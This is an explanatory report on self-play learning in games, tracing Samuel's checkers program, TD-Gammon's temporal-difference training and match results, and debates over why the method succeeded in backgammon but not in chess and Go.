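# Self-play learning from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero

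## What is self-play learning, and where did it begin?

In self-play learning, a computer program improves at a game by playing against itself and learning from the results. The program chooses the moves for both sides, so it needs no human opponent and, in the purest versions, no record of human play. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tried the method on checkers in the 1950s. Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, made it work for backgammon in 1991 with TD-Gammon, whose later versions came close to the best human players. The method was far less successful in chess and Go until the London company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without using any human games.

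All these programs faced a difficulty that is already present in the opening position of checkers. Each side has twelve pieces, and the player who moves first has seven legal moves, with nothing on the board to mark one of them as right. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that the games in his program's first test series averaged 68 moves, 34 to a side. A player learns whether it has won only at the end. If it has lost, some of its 34 moves were bad and most were probably fine, but the result doesn't show which were which. A player can also blunder and still win if the opponent blunders later. Working out how much credit or blame each earlier choice deserves is called the credit assignment problem. A program cannot avoid this problem by searching every possible line of play. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would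 involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond.

### The basic terms

A value function, or evaluation function, estimates the expected outcome of the game from a given position. A player with a perfect one could compare the positions that result from each of the seven opening moves and choose the best. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each legal move, in every position. Any value function can be turned into a policy by playing the move that leads to the highest value, but a program can also learn a policy directly, for instance by copying human players.

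Lookahead search makes up for an imperfect value function. The program follows possible moves and replies to some depth, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Game programmers call this backward step minimax and measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. The deeper the search, the less the accuracy of the value function matters, since a search that reached the end of the game would need no estimates.

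A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the standard kind, in which inputs pass through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. The squashing lets the network represent relations that a weighted sum alone cannot, such as a piece placement that is strong in one kind of position and weak in another.

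In supervised learning, the program trains on examples labelled with the right answer, which in games usually means positions paired with the moves that human experts chose. In reinforcement learning, the program receives only a reward signal, here the result of the game, and has to learn which moves led to it. Self-play is normally classed as reinforcement learning. It is attractive because the supply of games depends only on computing time and the opponent improves as the learner does.

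This report uses two units repeatedly, Elo points and FLOP. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the share of games won. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above the opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 76 per cent for a 200-point lead and 91 per cent for a 400-point lead. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and researchers state the computing used to train a system as a total number of FLOP.

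### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952, finished a version that learned in 1955, and showed it on television in February 1956. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning. The program took about 30 seconds per move on an IBM 704. It looked at least three plies ahead, went further whenever captures were pending, and stopped at 20 plies because by then it had filled the memory set aside for the search.

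The value function in Samuel's checkers program was a weighted sum of features, which were measurements of the board that he thought were related to good play, such as the number of squares to which a side could move, control of the centre, and a guarded back row. For each feature, the program multiplied the difference between the two sides by a weight, then added up the products. Samuel listed 38 features, but the program used only 16 at a time and replaced those that seemed to contribute least. He had also tried to describe positions more abstractly, without the usual concepts of checkers, but none of these attempts succeeded.

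At first he had one program learn while playing both sides, but the results were not good. So he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the program ended the game early, Beta took over Alpha's scoring system for the next game. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a deliberately crude change meant to get it out of a dead end.

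The more original part was the way in which Alpha learned between one move and the next. Samuel could not wait for the result of the game, which carries too little information about any single move. He relied instead on the fact that a score obtained by looking ahead is usually more trustworthy than a score read straight off the board. At each turn the program computed

delta = (score of the current position after lookahead) − (saved score of the position at its previous move)

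If delta was positive, the earlier position had been better than its score indicated, so the features that had counted in its favour should have more weight, and if delta was negative, they should have less. For example, if a position scored +4, mostly because of good mobility, and the lookahead one move later gave +10, then mobility should have more weight.

The program did not apply each correction at once. For every feature it kept a running correlation C between the sign of that feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and updated it by

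C(new) = C(old) + (±1 − C(old)) / N

with +1 where the two signs agreed and −1 where they differed. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so that early evidence could not swing the value wildly and recent evidence never stopped counting. The feature with the highest correlation received the largest weight, and the others followed in proportion, rounded to powers of two. Small details mattered a good deal. When Samuel compared the new score with one that the program had computed before its latest change of weights, the weights began to oscillate, much as an electrical circuit does when its feedback arrives late.

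All this made the score of a position resemble the score of the position it was likely to lead to. Samuel observed that doing this perfectly would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game every time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later developed the idea into what he called temporal-difference learning, which Tesauro's TD-Gammon uses.

### Why the scores could drift

Samuel pointed out a flaw in the argument in a footnote. Scores can agree with one another without having anything to do with winning. If a function gives every position the score 5, lookahead from any position also returns 5, so delta is always zero and the learning rule makes no corrections, yet the function is useless for choosing a move. Samuel's own example was a program that ends up counting the squares on the checkerboard.

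As a safeguard, Samuel fixed the weight of one feature, piece advantage, which counted a king as one and a half ordinary men. Captures therefore changed the score whatever the other weights were, and a feature could gain weight by predicting them. This meant the program was largely learning to predict material, which in checkers is a good but imperfect proxy for winning. If the sign of the piece-advantage term is reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and according to Samuel, learning can only make it better at losing its pieces.

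The result of a game decided whether Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system and whether Alpha got a black mark, but the program did not use the result to correct the weights. In Samuel's second series of tests, a programming error disabled the adoption step for part of the time. TD-Gammon later used the result directly, correcting the last estimate in each game towards the actual outcome.

### How well it played

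Samuel described a first series of 28 self-play games. In the first seven, Alpha won three and lost four, and the play was extremely poor. It won six of the next seven. In games 15 to 21 it won five and lost two, and some fairly good amateurs who tried the program at this stage found it "tricky but beatable". In the last seven it won two and lost five, although by then observers called it a better-than-average player. Alpha could improve and still lose to Beta because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements. Alpha's record against Beta therefore measured its lead over a recent version of itself and was a poor guide to its absolute strength. Samuel had to rely on human opponents to judge that.

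The weights had meanwhile been jumping about, with at least 20 different features holding the top position at one time or another. Samuel traced the trouble to several causes, two of which bear directly on credit assignment:

- A positive delta could simply mean that the opponent had played badly, in which case the program was learning to count on blunders. Samuel made the corrections after a positive delta more cautious.
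- The program ignored small deltas, so credit went to the positions just before a spectacular move, and the quiet moves that had prepared it got none. Samuel let the program reach further back, to the last position it had corrected, until the accumulated change was large enough to count.

After these and other fixes, Alpha played a second series of 28 games, winning 18, losing four and drawing six, and the weights were far steadier. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, and that he had not played enough games to show that the procedure was stable or would find the best weights.

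Samuel's main claim was that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. This is believable but modest, since he called himself "not a very good checker player". The program that learned by adjusting weights played weak openings, and after 28 games it had still not learned to win with two kings against one king in a double corner, an ending that is nearly always a win. No capture comes for many moves there, so a search of limited depth finds little difference between moves that make progress and moves that don't. Samuel's other learning method, which stored some 53,000 positions with their scores, showed the opposite pattern, with good openings, sound endings and a poor middle game. He concluded that adjusting weights works best where the consequences of a move are not long delayed.

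Eight years later, Samuel (1967) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the weight-adjusting method learned fairly fast at first but soon approached a plateau, which he attributed to the inadequacy of the features that people had supplied. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games of a 1965 match against the program by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Against R. W. Nealey, the United States blind checkers champion, the program drew five games and lost one. *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a UT Austin course page, puts the 1959 program at championship level, but Samuel's own record of its games does not support that.

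By then he had also shifted his effort away from self-play. He fed the program about 250,000 positions from recorded master games and adjusted its evaluation according to whether it agreed with the master's move, which amounts to supervised learning. He made the change partly for speed, since the program could process 300 to 600 book moves a minute but only about one a minute in actual play. He also replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which look up a value for a whole combination of features and so account for interactions between them. He compared the two methods using (L − H) / (L + H), where L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the master's choice and H is the number it rated as high or higher. A program that always rated the master's move above all others would score 1. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, and the tables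 reached 0.48 after about 175,000.

So much of the limit came from the form of the function and could be removed. But people still had to invent the features, and in 1967 Samuel judged that getting the program to generate its own was as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

### The programs that followed

The backgammon dates come from Tesauro. The dates for Monte Carlo tree search and for the Lee Sedol and Ke Jie matches come from *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning.

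- **1989:** Neurogammon, Tesauro's first neural network for backgammon, wins the International Computer Olympiad after training on expert games.
- **1991:** TD-Gammon 1.0, trained by self-play, loses only 13 points over 51 games against leading human players.
- **1992:** TD-Gammon 2.0 plays at the World Cup of Backgammon and loses 7 points over 38 games.
- **2006:** Monte Carlo tree search, a method of lookahead by repeated simulation, brings a strong advance in computer Go.
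- **2015:** AlphaGo Fan, the first of DeepMind's four versions, beats the professional Fan Hui.
- **2016:** AlphaGo Lee beats Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul.
- **2017:** AlphaGo Master beats Ke Jie in China, and DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, the only one of the four to use no human games.

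## How did TD-Gammon teach itself backgammon?

Tesauro's first backgammon programs learned from people. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a neural network on a large set of positions that a human expert had scored, and it reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. Tesauro then wrote Neurogammon, which learned from the records of 400 games in which he had played both sides himself. For every position in these games, training adjusted the network's weights so that it would rank Tesauro's move above the other legal moves. Backpropagation guided these adjustments by calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the network's output.

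Neurogammon used six networks to choose moves at different stages of the game and a seventh to decide when to double the stakes. Their inputs included the raw board contents and some hand-crafted features, such as the strength of a blockade. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports five wins and no losses in London, which made Neurogammon the first learning program to win a tournament.

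This kind of training needs an expert to supply the answers, which takes a lot of work, and the expert may be wrong. Tesauro considered this a serious problem in backgammon, where experts had recently abandoned many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. He used Neurogammon as a baseline for a different experiment, in which a network would get no expert moves.

### Why deep search was not an option

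Backgammon is a race between two players with 15 checkers each. They roll two dice to move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to take all their checkers off the end wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, known as a blot, hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. Winning before the opponent has taken off any checkers is called a gammon and counts double. A rare type of win, called a backgammon, counts triple. The players can also raise the stakes during the game with a doubling cube.

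Looking ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation because of the dice. Two dice give 21 distinct combinations, each with about 20 legal moves, for a total of roughly 420 possibilities per ply. Tesauro compared this with 30 to 40 in chess and 8 to 10 in checkers. A program that has already rolled would have to examine about 20 × 420 × 420, or 3.5 million, positions to cover its own moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves. One more ply brings the total to about 1.5 billion, whereas four plies of chess at 35 moves each come to 1.5 million. Backgammon also has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store in a table.

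Backgammon programs of that time had to judge positions well with little or no search, which made the game a good test for a learned value function.

### The network

Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1991) described the first networks that learned backgammon from self-play. For each of the board's 24 points, four input units encoded the number of White checkers and four encoded the number of Black checkers, for a total of 192 units. Six more encoded the checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, the checkers already taken off, and whose turn it was. None of these 198 inputs encoded knowledge about good play, such as the danger of leaving a blot.

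The inputs fed a single hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. Tesauro tried hidden layers of 10 to 40 units, as well as networks with no hidden layer. In the 40-unit network, every hidden unit received all 198 inputs, so the network had about 8,000 weights to learn. These weights started at random values.

In the simplest set-up, the network had one output, an estimate of White's probability of winning. TD-Gammon had four outputs, for a normal win or a gammon by either side. It ignored the rare triple win. Since a gammon counts double, the expected number of points for White, or equity, is

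equity = P(White wins normally) + 2 × P(White wins a gammon) − P(Black wins normally) − 2 × P(Black wins a gammon)

For example, if the four outputs are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, White's equity is 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.25 points. White would win 60 per cent of such games, and the gammons add a little to the advantage.

Tesauro left the doubling cube out of training. During matches, a formula from the 1970s turned the network's estimates into doubling decisions, which occasionally went badly wrong.

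### Playing both sides

The same network chose the moves for White and Black. Each turn in a training game went as follows:

1. The program rolled the dice and listed the legal moves.
2. The network scored the position that each move would produce.
3. The program made the move with the best score for the side to play, so it picked the highest estimate for White and the lowest for Black.
4. The learning rule compared the new estimate with the previous one and adjusted the weights.

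TD-Gammon chose moves greedily, always playing the one it rated best and never trying a lower-rated move for exploration. The dice gave its games variety, which is an important part of why the method worked in backgammon.

There were reasons to expect that the method wouldn't work. With random weights, both sides played terribly, and Tesauro found that a game could last several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 in competent play. The network would have to learn about all of those moves from a single result at the end. The correct estimates also changed during training, because the chances of winning from a position depend on how both sides play, and the network played differently as it learned. Proofs that temporal-difference learning settles on the right answer covered only much simpler cases, with linear functions and a fixed way of playing. The network might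 therefore have got stuck playing badly, with estimates that matched its bad play.

### The TD(λ) rule

The learning rule is TD(λ), a version of Sutton's temporal-difference learning. After each move it changes the weights by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with the sum running from k = 1 to t

The symbols mean the following:

- **w(t)** is the full list of the network's weights at step t, where each step is one ply.
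- **Y(t)** is the network's estimate for the position at step t. With four outputs, the program works out the weight change for each output and adds up the four changes.
- **Y(t+1) − Y(t)** is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which the estimate changed from one position to the next.
- **α** (alpha) is the learning rate, a small number that keeps any single game from changing the weights too much.
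- **∇Y(k)** is the gradient of the estimate for position k. For each weight, it gives the rate at which that estimate would rise if the weight rose slightly. Backpropagation computes it.
- **λ** (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly an error corrects earlier estimates. An error at step t affects the estimate for position k with weight λ^(t−k), so the effect shrinks with every step back in time.

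At the end of the game there is no next estimate, so the actual result z takes its place. If f is the last position, the final error is z − Y(f). In the one-output set-up, z is 1 if White won and 0 if Black won.

A very short example shows the effect. Suppose that a game has three positions, that the network's estimates of White's chances are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, and that White then wins. Let α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the values that Tesauro used after some tuning. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each position its own separate estimate, as in a lookup table, and hold the estimates fixed until the game is over. The gradient is then 1 for a position's own entry and 0 for the others. The three errors are

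0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10
0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05
1 − 0.55 = +0.45

The last position receives only the last error, the middle position receives the last two, and the opening position receives all three. The corrections are

opening position: 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.7² × 0.45) ≈ +0.029
middle position: 0.1 × (−0.05 + 0.7 × 0.45) ≈ +0.027
last position: 0.1 × 0.45 = +0.045

Other values of λ give quite different corrections from the same game:

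| Position | Estimate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.50 | +0.010 | +0.029 | +0.050 |
| Middle | 0.60 | −0.005 | +0.027 | +0.040 |
| Last | 0.55 | +0.045 | +0.045 | +0.045 |

With λ = 0, each estimate moves only towards the next one. The middle estimate falls, even though White won, because the position after it looked slightly worse. In this game, the win directly affects only the last position's estimate. It affects earlier estimates gradually, over later games that pass through similar positions. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out and every estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the final result. This removes any dependence on the network's own guesses, but gives every position full credit for the win, including those that a lucky roll rescued. Intermediate values of λ are a compromise. Small values performed about equally well, and after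 1992 Tesauro trained TD-Gammon with λ = 0, which halved the computing needed.

In a real network, unlike this table, all positions share the same weights. If the rule raises the estimate for one position, it also raises the estimates for similar positions, which is how a network can evaluate positions that did not occur in training. The weights also change after every move rather than at the end of the game. This takes little computation because the program doesn't have to go back through the game at each step. It can keep one running sum of gradients, multiply it by λ at each move and add the newest gradient.

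Training on the actual result also closes the loophole in Samuel's rule, which a function could satisfy by giving every position the same score. In TD-Gammon, a network that always output 0.5 would have no error during the game but an error of 0.5 at the end, so training would keep changing it. Tesauro therefore needed no intermediate goal like Samuel's piece advantage.

### What the network learned from the raw board

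Tesauro tested his networks against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems that played at about the level of typical commercial software. By his estimate, human beginners won about 40 per cent of games against it, decent intermediate players about 60 per cent and experts about 75 per cent. An untrained network with random weights won about 1 per cent.

After 200,000 games of self-play, a network with 40 hidden units won 66.2 per cent. In the first few thousand games the networks learned elementary tactics, such as hitting blots, playing safe and building new points, and after several tens of thousands they learned more sophisticated ideas. Larger networks did better but needed more games. Networks with 10 hidden units or none took about 50,000 games to reach their final level, and the 20-unit network took about 100,000. Training the 40-unit network took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

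For comparison, Tesauro trained networks with the same input coding on human expert moves from more than 15,000 positions. The best of these won 59.4 per cent of its games against Gammontool. The self-play network won 55 per cent of 10,000 games against this expert-trained network. It also split 10,000 games evenly with Neurogammon, which had hand-crafted features as well as expert examples. Tests of this length are accurate to about one percentage point.

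The reason self-play won is less clear, because the two kinds of network differed in both the source of their training signal and the amount of data they saw. At 50 moves or more per game, 200,000 games contain at least 10 million positions, several hundred times as many as the expert database. The experiment shows that self-play can produce enough positions to outperform training on a fixed set of expert ones. That is probably more useful in practice than knowing whether a network learns more from a self-play position than from an expert one, which the experiment doesn't show.

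Tesauro suggested that self-play has the further advantage of giving a network practice in the kinds of position its own style produces, whereas a network that imitates experts may reach positions it can't handle. The networks that learned from experts picked up the experts' preference for blocking, which often led to complicated positions that the networks couldn't evaluate properly. The self-play networks tended towards running and tactical play.

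Tesauro also looked inside the 40-unit network and found that some hidden units had learned to measure recognisable features of the position. One responded mainly to which side was ahead in the race. Another responded to conditions that help a Black attack succeed: strong Black points near home, and White checkers that were waiting to re-enter or exposed to a hit. Tesauro concluded that the network had apparently solved Samuel's old problem of getting a program to invent its own features. It had invented some useful ones, but it still played only at a strong intermediate level.

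### Hand-crafted features come back

The program that played the famous matches used a different network. Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features to the raw board input, doubled the hidden layer to 80 units and trained the network for more than 300,000 games, which took over a month. Its more than 25,000 weights imply a little over 300 inputs, roughly a hundred more than the raw board needs. It won 73 per cent of games against Gammontool and nearly 60 per cent against Neurogammon, and it became the basis for TD-Gammon 1.0. All later versions also used hand-crafted features.

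Tesauro (1994), in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, rated the network with no built-in knowledge as a strong intermediate player and the network with extra features as a strong master. Popular accounts often merge these two results. For example, the Gammon Press page for *Learning from the Machine*, a book by the former world champion Bill Robertie about his games with the program, describes a system that started with only the rules and approached what its developers considered world-class play within months. The 40-unit network started with only the rules, but it was its successors that reached that playing strength.

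The rise from 66 to 73 per cent against Gammontool is a rough upper bound on how much the features contributed in that first step, because the later network was also larger and trained for longer. Tesauro's experiments with the raw board stopped at 40 hidden units, when performance was still improving with size, so a raw-board network of 80 units might have closed part of the gap. But the features were the ones Neurogammon already had, and Tesauro thought them relatively simple, so better ones might have helped more.

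Expert knowledge in TD-Gammon was limited to the inputs. People chose features that might be useful, but they gave the network no examples of good moves. It learned which moves were good and how much each feature mattered through self-play.

### The versions and their results

Version 2.0 added a little lookahead during play. Versions up to 1.0 used 1-ply play, which scores only the positions immediately after each legal move. With 2-ply play, the program first discarded moves that looked poor. For each remaining move, it went through the opponent's 21 possible rolls, used the network to find the best reply to each, and averaged the resulting scores. A double such as 3-3 counted half as much as a roll such as 3-1, since two dice can produce 3-1 in two ways. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 looked one ply further but examined fewer rolls.

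| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Opponents | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network (1991) | 40 | 200,000 | 1-ply | Neurogammon | 50% of 10,000 games |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | 300,000 | 1-ply | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | −13 points in 51 games (−0.25 per game) |
| 2.0 (1992) | 40 or 80 | 800,000 | 2-ply | Woolsey, Sylvester and others | −7 points in 38 games (−0.18) |
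| 2.1 (1993) | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2-ply | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games (−0.03) |
| 3.0 (1995) | 80 | 1,500,000 | 3-ply | Kazaross | Won a 25-point match |
| 3.1 (1998) | 160 | over 6,000,000 | 3-ply | Davis | −8 points in 100 games (−0.08) |

Tesauro's papers of 1991 and 1995 confirm the designs of the raw network and version 1.0, as well as the points and games for versions up to 2.1. The other figures come from later accounts and are less certain. Those accounts disagree on whether version 2.0 had 40 or 80 hidden units.

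The opponents were among the best in the world. Robertie and Paul Magriel were both former world champions, Malcolm Davis was the 11th-highest rated player in 1991, Joe Sylvester had won the World Cup, and Kit Woolsey was rated in the top ten year after year. TD-Gammon's improvement also looks impressive, from losing a quarter of a point per game to almost breaking even in about two years.

But the samples are too small to establish that trend. Every game moves the score by at least one point, so between evenly matched players the standard deviation of a single result is at least 1 point. The average over 40 games has a standard error of at least 1/√40, or 0.16 points. The usual margin of two standard errors either way is at least 0.32 points, more than the whole difference between versions 1.0 and 2.1. Even the 13-point loss over 51 games fits equally well with a program as strong as its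 opponents and one half a point per game weaker.

The true uncertainty is larger, because gammons and the doubling cube can make a single game worth many points. In the 1998 match against Davis, the program lost 32 points in one game by doubling when it should not have and then losing a gammon. It was 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. That one game raises the match's standard error to at least 0.33 points per game, so the final deficit of 0.08 points per game is weak evidence that Davis played better. The result of the 40-game session with version 2.1 was just as uncertain, since Robertie trailed until the last game.

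The number of games won is no more informative. Before the public matches, an early version with features played Robertie for a day and lost 18 games to 13. A player exactly as good as Robertie would do that badly or worse about 24 per cent of the time.

### Other evidence of its strength

The program's moves gave experts far more evidence of its skill than the final scores did, since each game contains dozens of decisions. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players. On the same scale, he put the best earlier commercial program at −0.66 and Hans Berliner's program BKG, which had beaten the world champion in a short match in 1979, at −0.3 to −0.4. After the 40-game session, he thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. Woolsey went further and wrote that its positional judgement was "far better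 than mine", although he still claimed an advantage in some technical positions.

These opinions come from experts, but they are partly subjective. Rollouts are more objective. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. By rolling out each candidate move, an analyst can estimate how many points a player's choice gave away. Later rollouts of the session with Robertie showed that TD-Gammon 2.1 lost an estimated 0.163 points per game through errors in moving checkers, while Robertie lost 0.188. In the 1998 match, version 3.1 lost an estimated 0.050 points per game through such errors, and Davis lost 0.183.

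Rollouts also have a weakness, because the program playing out the games makes mistakes. Tesauro argued that these mistakes matter less than one might expect, since even programs of intermediate strength had produced reliable rollouts in most normal positions. This is probably because the same program plays both sides, so many of its errors cancel out. Rollouts are much better evidence than a margin of one or eight points, and they suggest that TD-Gammon moved its checkers at least as well as the top players by 1993 and clearly better by 1998.

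In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro claimed that the program surpassed the best human players when it used shallow lookahead. The rollouts support this for checker play. The match scores can't confirm or refute it, but the 32-point loss shows that the program could still make serious doubling errors despite its strong checker play.

The learning result does not depend on the matches, and other people reproduced it. For a master's thesis, Boyan (1992) wrote his own version of the program and confirmed Tesauro's findings. According to Tesauro, several other programmers had repeated the success by 2002, and at least two of their programs also appeared to play at a superhuman level.

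### How experts dropped the opening "slot"

TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a risky move called slotting. This left a lone checker, or blot, on the 5 point. That point is valuable to hold, and a player whose blot survives the next turn has a good chance of covering it with a second checker. The opponent's two rearmost checkers stand four spaces away, so 15 of the 36 possible rolls of two dice hit the blot, a risk of about 42 per cent.

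The alternative was to split the two back checkers by using the 1 to move one of them from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992, Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, including rollouts by the program in which splitting did better. Tesauro reported that a few top players then tried the split, had some notable tournament successes and attracted followers. By 1995, nearly all players chose the split, and the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

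TD-Gammon had produced the rollouts that supported its own preference, so a flaw in its play could have influenced the conclusion. The tournament successes provided some independent support, but a few good results are weak evidence in a game with this much luck. The change also did not last for every roll, as the slot had reappeared for the 2-1 by 2006.

A more surprising disagreement arose over a position from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had rolled 4-4, which gives a player four moves of four spaces. He used two to hit an enemy blot and make his 4 point, and the other two to bring a pair of checkers from the 11 point to the 7 point, where they would help to block the opponent. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose the same first two moves but used the other two to advance two back checkers from the 21 point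 to the 17 point. Experts considered the 21 point a better defensive position than the 17 point, and the 7 point a better block than the 11 point. But in TD-Gammon's rollout, its own choice scored nearly a tenth of a point higher than Sylvester's, a large margin for a single decision at this level. According to Tesauro, most experts accepted the result and came to value the 17 point more highly in general.

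An expert labelling that position for Neurogammon would almost certainly have marked Sylvester's move as correct. Supervised training would then have taught the network to play that move, whereas a network trained by self-play could learn a different one.

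## Why did self-play work in backgammon and stall in chess and Go?

TD-Gammon's method was simple enough for other programmers to copy, and within a few years they had tried it on chess, Go, Othello and checkers. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore wrote in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) that experiments with other games had sometimes produced interesting learning, but nothing close to TD-Gammon's success. This may seem surprising, because chess and Go have no dice, so luck doesn't obscure the connection between good moves and winning.

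### Tesauro's explanations

TD-Gammon played at master level even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and the choice between two good moves can depend on a much smaller difference. Tesauro explained that most of the error cancels when comparing moves, because the positions a player can reach with one roll are similar and the network overestimates or underestimates them all by about the same amount.

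This can make a big difference. If each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors for two positions have correlation ρ, then the error in the difference between the two estimates has standard deviation

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Suppose that the network's errors in evaluating moves are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 points, and that one move is really 0.03 points better than another. If the errors on the two moves are independent, the network would pick the better move only about 58 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, it would do so about 98 per cent of the time. The 0.99 is made up for illustration, as Tesauro did not report a correlation.

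The errors cancel only if similar positions also have similar true values. In backgammon they usually do, because a position's value is an average over all future rolls, and moving one checker by one space normally changes that average only a little. In chess, perfect play from any position leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so position values in backgammon are easier for them to learn than those in chess.

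The dice also force a program to play through many different positions. Without them, a program playing itself might repeat a few kinds of game and settle on a terrible strategy, with estimates that are consistent only within the narrow range of positions it produces. Tesauro noted that researchers had seen such failures in checkers and Go. The dice also help games end. Backgammon checkers only move backwards when the opponent hits them, so even two random players finish eventually and the network gets a result to learn from. In some other games, two untrained players could shuffle their pieces back and forth forever.

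Tesauro's remaining explanation concerned the early stages of training. In its first few thousand games, the network learned ideas such as "blots are bad", which need only a weighted sum of the raw inputs. A linear function like this already plays better than a typical human beginner. The network later learned ideas that depend on context. For example, holding the 7 point is useful early in the game, as a block and a landing spot, but becomes a liability once a player has brought all the other checkers home. The network could therefore reach reasonable play using simple ideas, then learn the harder ones from games played at that level.

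In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (2000), Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, who developed the chess program KnightCap, pointed out another difference between the games. TD-Gammon could compete with people while looking only one ply ahead, perhaps because people can't look far ahead in backgammon either. But a chess program has to search deeply to avoid tactical mistakes, so it needs a fast evaluation function, which ruled out neural networks on the computers of the time.

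Tesauro worked out his explanations after the fact and from backgammon alone, but they led to predictions. In 1995 he guessed that a linear function of the raw board would be less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, and that such a function might play much worse than a beginner. He also expected games without dice to need an artificial source of variety, such as random starting positions or occasional random moves.

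### Was TD learning necessary?

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1997), Pollack and Blair attributed the program's success mostly to backgammon itself and to self-play, and little to TD learning. They expanded the argument in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998). They tested it by replacing TD learning with the crudest method they could think of. If that also worked, TD learning could not be the main reason for TD-Gammon's success.

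They used a network much like Tesauro's smaller ones, with 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. The inputs described the raw board, except for one that indicated whether the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained. The network improved by hill-climbing:

1. The program copied the current network, the champion, and added a little random noise to every weight to make a challenger.
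2. The two networks played games in pairs, using the same dice rolls for both games of a pair but swapping sides.
3. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's.

The only information this method takes from a match is whether the challenger passed. It does not estimate the chance of winning or assign credit to particular moves.

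An earlier version had replaced the champion outright whenever the champion lost most of the games. That version improved quickly and then, in Pollack and Blair's words, "sank into mediocrity", because a worse challenger could win by luck. The four-game test was not very reliable either. If the games were independent, a challenger as good as the champion would pass about 31 per cent of the time. Pollack and Blair reduced the damage by reusing the dice rolls and taking small steps. They also raised the requirement during training to five wins out of six after 10,000 rounds and seven out of eight after 70,000. An equal challenger would pass this last test only 3.5 per cent of the time.

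After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences and released publicly. Pollack and Blair's best networks won about 45 per cent. Only one of ten further runs with the same schedule produced a competitive player. Pollack and Blair then changed the program to make the test harder only when more than 15 per cent of challengers were passing. All ten new runs succeeded, although none quite matched the original.

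They gave two main reasons why such a weak method could work. One was that self-play provides an opponent of the right strength. They compared networks trained by self-play with networks trained against a fixed weak, medium or strong opponent. Against the weak opponent, learning started fast and then slowed as the network began to win most games. Against the strong one, it started slowly because the network hardly ever won. Self-play kept the chance of winning near 50 per cent and worked better than training against any of the three fixed opponents.

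Self-play also worked in backgammon because games stay undecided for a long time. Pollack and Blair took positions from their best network's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent. Almost every move therefore had some effect on the result, whereas in many other games an early blunder makes the remaining moves almost irrelevant.

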